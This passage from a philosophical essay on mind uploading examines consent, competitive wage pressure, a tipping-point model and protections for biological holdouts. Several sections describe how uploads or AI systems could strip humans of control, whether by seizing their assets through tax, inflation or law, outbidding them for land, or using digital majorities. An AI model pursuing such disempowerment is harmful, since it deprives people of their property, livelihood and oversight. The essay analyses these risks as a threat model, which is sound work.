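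Individual choice is therefore the best of the three rules for deciding who uploads, but it doesn't determine how clinics should operate or what holdouts should receive. People can reasonably vote on those matters. Governments change traffic rules, which affect how many people die on the roads, without getting each driver's consent.

### What a defensible procedure might include

A government could license uploading in stages, first for volunteers close to death and then for a limited number of healthy adults each year. Engineers could find faults before they affected many people, and the public would have time to think. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that advanced AI may force societies to make hard-to-reverse decisions very quickly, and cites Robert F. Kennedy's opinion that the American government would have taken a far riskier course in the Cuban missile crisis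 if it had had only 24 hours to decide. But if uploading works, about 55 million people would die for each year of delay, based on Bostrom's daily figure. The early stages would also not settle whether people survive uploading or whether uploads are conscious, so a government that waited for proof might never get it.

Feygin and colleagues want volunteers to prove that they understand every part of the consent form, and to live with the research team for as long as the project can afford, so that they have time to withdraw. Billions of people couldn't live with a research team, but they could take a test and wait a year. But the test might mostly measure education, and a clinic could pass anyone who paid. It would be better for independent advisers to conduct the test as a conversation and, if someone failed, to help them try again.

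A minimum age of 21 would exclude some people who were mature enough to decide at 17. Governments could make an exception for the dying. A minimum of 45 would do much more to preserve the species, because most people who wanted biological children would have had them by then. But it would keep competent adults in bodies they did not want for the sake of a species they might not care about, which is the kind of interference Sandberg's right forbids.

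Volunteers could instead maintain a protected biological population, but their children would not have volunteered. They would have to learn enough about the uploads' world to make a real choice, and be free to leave at 21. If half of each generation left before having children, the women who stayed would need to have about four children each, instead of two, to keep the population steady. Few would want that many, so the community would probably shrink, delaying the end of biological humanity by a few generations.

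## Whether economic competition would leave a free choice

A woman who left such a community at 21 might upload because she is curious about life as an upload, or because nobody would pay her enough to feed a biological body. The pressure variant is about people in the second position, who know what the procedure involves and are not threatened by anyone, but can't afford to stay biological.

### How copying lowers wages

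Robin Hanson worked out the economics of uploading in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), before his book *The Age of Em* (2016), where "em" is his word for a brain emulation. He imagines an uploaded contract lawyer deciding whether to let someone copy her. The copy would start with all her training but no job, spouse or possessions. She agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. The copy doesn't need savings, because an investor can lend it the price of its hardware and take repayments out of its wages.

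Every copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers, so their pay falls. Even if most uploaded lawyers refuse to be copied on these terms, the few who agree can keep copying themselves until pay reaches the lowest level they will accept. By then, a large fraction of all contract lawyers are copies of one woman. Biological populations grow too slowly to have this effect, since a child takes decades to raise and train, whereas a copy can start work at once.

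Suppose it costs $2,000 a year to run an upload and $10,000 a year to keep a biological human alive. If lawyers earn $60,000, it is profitable to copy an upload to work as one. More copies push the wage down, but copying is still profitable at $10,000 and stops only when the wage gets close to $2,000. At that wage an upload can just cover its running costs, while a biological lawyer doing the same work earns a fifth of what she needs to live.

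In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect wages to fall towards what it takes to keep a machine running, which may be too little for a human to live on. They consider a case in which the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson says that all humans would quickly have to retire. People can usually find work alongside machines because people and machines are good at different things, but uploads are so like us that if they are better at some jobs, they are probably better at nearly all of them.

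It is less obvious that low wages would give anyone a reason to upload. Hanson expects most uploads to be copies of the best few hundred humans. An ordinary accountant who uploaded would not get her old salary back, because she would be competing with many copies of a brilliant accountant, all working for little more than their running costs. But she would cost less to maintain. If she had $100,000 in savings and earned no interest, the money would last ten years if she kept her body or fifty if she uploaded.

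Someone with no savings might be unable to afford either food or a scan, and lenders would prefer to finance people whose copies would earn more. The poorest people might therefore starve without ever having the chance to upload, which would be a catastrophe they clearly had not consented to.

Hanson's scenario also assumes that uploads arrive before AI systems with human-level intelligence. AI has since advanced much faster than brain emulation, so cheap AI workers will probably push wages down before uploads do. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives, as a guess, about a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. If that happened, many people would already be unable to live on their earnings when the first uploading clinics opened.

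### Living on investments

People without wages need not be poor. Hanson argues that an upload economy would produce far more wealth than ours, and that anyone who owned a share of it, for example through funds that lent money to uploads, could stop working and still get richer. *The Age of Em* describes biological humans living far from the uploads' cities, mostly in comfortable retirement. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make a similar prediction about AI in *Life after work*. They expect wages to collapse but most people to become much better off, because wages are only one source of income.

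In a 2016 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan finds it strange that Hanson calls such people marginalised. He argues that if foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90% of the industrial world's financial assets and housing, we would call them fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge.

Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* replies that Hanson is too optimistic. Uploads that think much faster than we do would probably find a way to take the investors' income, and biological humans would then go extinct unless the uploads chose to give them some kind of welfare. The uploads could take the income without violence, by taxing foreign shareholders, letting inflation reduce the value of old loans, or rewriting company law.

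Caplan put a number on this risk in another Econlib post (2016). In one of our years, uploads would live through thousands of subjective years, enough for roughly a hundred generations. If each generation had only a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance of a seizure within a year would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 40%, and within five years about 92%. Hanson answered that he had offered a "reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and that the age of uploads might last only a year or two.

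Caplan's calculation assumes that each generation faces the same risk of seizure, regardless of what happened in earlier ones. If the risk depends mostly on how stable the law is, fifty generations without a seizure would be evidence that the risk is low for the next fifty. Still, a biological investor would need her property rights to last through what uploads experienced as thousands of years, and very few human institutions have lasted that long.

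Hanson is hopeful because uploads would depend on the same laws and banks as everyone else. Short people don't kill tall people and take their houses, partly because they know that another group, such as blond people, might be next. This argument is good when the victims are hard to separate from everybody else, but having a body is a much clearer difference than being tall. Uploads could confiscate biological people's property without making any upload feel less secure. They would be more likely to hold back out of affection for biological friends and relatives.

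Investments also help only people who have some. Hanson says humans would be rich "collectively". He advises everyone to get assets or insurance well in advance, since the change might take only five years once it began, but billions of people have nothing to invest.

### How people could lose control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their future without anyone planning it. One co-author is David Krueger, who with Andrew Critch had earlier listed the question of universal uploading. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did the work better, companies and countries that kept humans in charge would fall behind those that did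 not.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy and producing what they need is no longer profitable.

Kulveit and colleagues consider AI systems that may not want what people want. Faithful uploads would still want friendship, gossip and a say in government, so an economy run for them would satisfy many human desires, but it might do less to meet the needs of human bodies. A wheat field could be worth more to uploads as a site for solar panels, and even with no ill will, they could outbid the people who eat the wheat.

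The uploads' values might also change. Hanson expects lenders to favour people who will work hard for very little, so most uploads would be people of this kind after many rounds of copying. He also expects these uploads to find children a poor investment. They might have little sympathy for someone who wanted a house and four children without having a job.

Biological people might even hand over control for good reasons. Uploads who were conscious and remembered having human rights would ask to keep their property and votes, and refusing would be hard to justify. But if each copy could vote, one upload could become a million voters in an afternoon. Shulman and Bostrom point out that ordinary democratic principles would entitle a digital majority to control the welfare budget and property law. Replacement would then be semi-voluntary, because people would have agreed to each extension of rights,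 perhaps rightly, without agreeing to become a small minority that the majority considered expensive. Some uploads might then find Shiller's case for replacement persuasive.

None of this is inevitable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people still did some jobs better than AI, people would keep some of their bargaining power.

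### A tipping point

Competition could also make everyone worse off than they were before uploading became common. In the following model, the numbers stand for how good a person's life is, and everyone has the same preferences:

- Uploading is worth 7, however many others have done it.
- Staying biological is worth 10, minus 6 times the share of people who have uploaded.

Staying biological gets worse because schools close, prices rise and friends leave. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar effect with AI. The more of social life it mediates, the more people lose by not using it.

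| Share who have uploaded | Value of staying | Value of uploading | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7 | Stay |
| 25% | 8.5 | 7 | Stay |
| 50% | 7 | 7 | Either |
| 75% | 5.5 | 7 | Upload |
| Nearly all | 4 | 7 | Upload |

Once more than half have uploaded, everyone else is better off uploading too. Everyone started at 10 and ends up at 7. Nobody has lied or used force, and each person who uploads after the halfway point chooses the better of the two lives available.

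In the dilemma about keeping biological humanity going, each person did better by uploading, no matter what the others did. Here nobody wants to go first, so something else has to bring the share of people who have uploaded up to half. Dying patients might provide some of those uploads, since staying is worth much less than 10 to them. A government could also pay people to upload. If the payment made uploading worth 9, the tipping point would fall from a half to a sixth. Once the share passed half, the government could stop paying and people would continue to upload.

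The loss comes from the harm people do to one another by uploading. At the halfway point, one more person who uploads gains nothing and lowers the value of each remaining biological life by less than a billionth of a point, which adds up to about 3 points across four billion lives. Nobody notices the effect of a single upload, and the person who uploads doesn't have to compensate the others for it.

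The model's result depends heavily on the assumption that everyone has the same preferences. A woman who agrees with Olson that uploading is death might value it at 0, and she would stay biological even when that was worth only 4. The model explains how a minority of uploads could grow into a large majority, but competition alone would not lead people like her to upload.

### Threats and offers

Suppose a bookkeeper called Rosa can no longer earn enough to eat, and a clinic offers to upload her for free. She understands the risks and accepts. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone has coerced her.

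Many philosophers think that only threats coerce. A robber threatens to make you worse off if you refuse, while an employer offers to make you better off if you accept. As *Coercive Wage Offers* explains, this seems to imply that employers never coerce people simply by offering them work, and some philosophers have responded by arguing that offers can coerce too.

Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline used to judge if it would leave the person worse or better off. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, describes two baselines. Robert Nozick compared a proposal with the normal course of events. Harry Frankfurt objected that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they used to be, yet he is only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt preferred to compare the proposal with how things would go if the person making it were absent.

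Without the clinic, Rosa would still be starving, so by Frankfurt's test the clinic has made her an offer. But without all the clinics and the uploads they have produced, she might still have her job. Each clinic has improved her options, even though together they have removed the best one. The test was meant for a single robber or merchant, and it is unclear how it applies when thousands of businesses cause harm without coordinating.

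Alan Wertheimer argued that a proposal is coercive only if the person has no reasonable alternative and accepting would leave her worse off than she has a right to be in relation to whoever makes it. A lifeguard who demands a large payment before rescuing a drowning man coerces him, because the man has a right to be rescued. Rosa probably has no right to be fed by the clinic, but she may have a right to be fed by her government. In that case, officials who stopped her food allowance and offered her a free scan instead would be acting like the lifeguard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer thought that different comparisons suit different questions. That seems right, since whether the clinic may go ahead is a different question from whether Rosa has had a fair deal.

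*Are Markets Coercive?* rejects two simpler answers. Some libertarians hold that voluntary exchange is free of coercion by definition, so nothing that happened to Rosa in the market could count as coercion. Followers of Robert Hale argue that property is coercive because the state enforces it, but that reasoning also implies that anyone who keeps both kidneys is coercing the patient who needs one.

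### Options that people would rather not have

Even an honest offer can harm the person who receives it. The philosophers Gerald Dworkin and David Velleman have both argued that more options can leave people worse off. A night cashier, for example, is safer if she can't open the safe, because robbers have less reason to threaten her. Velleman also gives the example of a dinner invitation. Once it arrives, you can still spend the evening at home, but you can no longer do so without making a decision and turning someone down.

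Velleman, writing about the right to die, worried that if patients could ask for death, they would have to justify staying alive, including to relatives who were tired of looking after them. Cheap uploading could put the same pressure on anyone whose body is expensive to maintain. Today, an old man with a bad hip is unlucky. If everyone else had uploaded, his insurer and his children might see the bad hip as a result of his choice to keep his body. He could refuse to upload, but he could no longer stay biological without others expecting him to explain why.

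One reply is that economic change has always put this kind of pressure on people. When most families bought cars, shops moved out of town and bus routes closed, so people who would rather have walked had to buy cars too. Handloom weavers went to work in mills because they could no longer sell their cloth. If such pressure made consent invalid, hardly anyone would have validly consented to take a job.

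The reply is good as far as the clinic is concerned. The clinic should be much more careful than a car dealer, because a driver can sell her car, while Rosa can't get her body back and may not survive the procedure. But if it refused everyone under financial pressure, it would leave Rosa to starve in order to protect her freedom.

People can give valid consent under pressure and still have a complaint against whoever is responsible for the pressure. If a machine crushes a worker's leg, she can consent to an amputation, and the surgeon who performs it does not wrong her. But her consent doesn't excuse the employer who removed the machine's safety guard. Similarly, the clinic may rely on Rosa's consent, but a government that could easily have fed her can't cite that consent in its defence. A company that bought up farmland and then sold uploads to the people it had priced out of food would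 be responsible both for the uploads and for the hunger that led people to buy them.

### How hard it is to reach zero

Competition could explain why most people upload, but biological humanity would end only if nobody stayed behind and had children. If the biological population starts at eight billion and falls by a constant fraction *r* each year, after allowing for births, it would take ln(8,000,000,000) ÷ −ln(1 − *r*) years to fall to one person.

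| Net fall each year | Left after 50 years | Left after 100 years | Time until one person is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 616 million | 47 million | About 445 years |
| 20% | 114,000 | 2 | About 102 years |

A net fall of 5% a year is extremely fast, halving the population every 13 or 14 years. The fall would probably slow, because the people most eager to upload would go first. If births stopped, as in the base case, the last biological human would be gone within about 120 years whatever the rate of uploading. The slower timetable therefore requires some people to keep having children, and those people could prevent extinction.

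Hanson mentions that the Hutterites, a religious group in North America, averaged nine children per family for a century. Ignoring early deaths, such a community could lose seven of every nine children to uploading and still replace itself. Even a much less fertile group could persist. A group of 10,000 people growing by 2% a year would number about 67 million after 445 years, by which time a population shrinking by 5% a year would be down to its last member.

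Among eight billion people, some would surely consider uploading a sin or a form of suicide and bring up their children to agree. If biological humans disappeared entirely, that would therefore be reason to suspect that someone had taken the holdouts' land or let them starve. Foragers are a discouraging precedent, since those who survived the spread of farming did so mostly in places where farmers didn't want to live. The holdouts might instead all have changed their minds. Children do leave religious communities, and a group whose neighbours never aged might find it hard to keep its children.

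### What would protect the holdouts

A society could prevent the tipping point without fully compensating holdouts for what they lose. In the model above, if public support halved that loss, from 6 points to 3, staying biological would be worth at least 7 points however many people uploaded. Nobody would then be pushed into uploading, though people who wanted to upload still could.

A guaranteed income is the simplest form of support, but Shulman and Bostrom explain why paying everyone the same amount would fail. Uploads could multiply until each payment fell below what a human needs. Paying people according to how much they would benefit would be even worse for humans, because the money that kept a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year. A workable scheme would have to favour biological people or limit the copying of uploads.

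Limits on copying seem easier to defend. Shulman and Bostrom observe that if humans could make a baby every few minutes by tipping garden waste into a machine, we would certainly regulate reproduction. The law might require people to deposit enough money to support each new child, and might make anyone who copied himself share one vote with his copies. Such rules need not treat uploads as inferior, since they would apply to anyone who could reproduce that quickly.

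Supporting holdouts could take only a small share of what uploads produced. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which humans receive 0.01% of all resources and digital minds receive the rest. If uploads made the economy a thousand times larger, the human share would equal a tenth of today's world output. That would give each of 80 million holdouts about ten times today's average output per person, but it would give each of eight billion people only a tenth of that average, so the percentage would have to be higher while most people were still biological.

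Making sure the payments continue is harder. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who live on state support lose influence over the state. They compare this to oil-rich countries, where governments that don't depend on taxes have less reason to listen to taxpayers. Shulman and Bostrom consider designing digital minds from scratch so that a majority would want to honour the arrangement, though they see an ethical problem with shaping minds to guarantee their consent. Changing uploads in this way would make them unfaithful copies, so biological people would have to persuade them to keep paying.

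Holdouts with land would depend less on payments because they could grow their own food. Hanson expects uploads to crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while". But holdouts could lose reserved land if someone more powerful wanted it. In 1868 the United States promised the Black Hills to the Sioux by treaty, then took the land back nine years later, after prospectors found gold there.

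Separate jurisdictions would go further. Biological people might govern their own territory, perhaps the whole Earth if uploads could live elsewhere, and uploads would have no vote there. This would stop a digital majority from voting away the holdouts' land or pensions. Hanson argues against segregating uploads because violence is more common between groups that live apart. He would rather they work, trade and make friends with everyone else. The two ideas are compatible if the border restricts only voting, just as many Canadians have American colleagues and relatives but can't vote in American elections.

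A biological state would still be unable to defend itself if its neighbours invaded. It would have its best chance of securing land and legal guarantees early, while uploads were few and still needed things that biological people owned, such as power stations and chip factories. Most of the first uploads would also have children or old friends who were still biological, and would want them to be safe.
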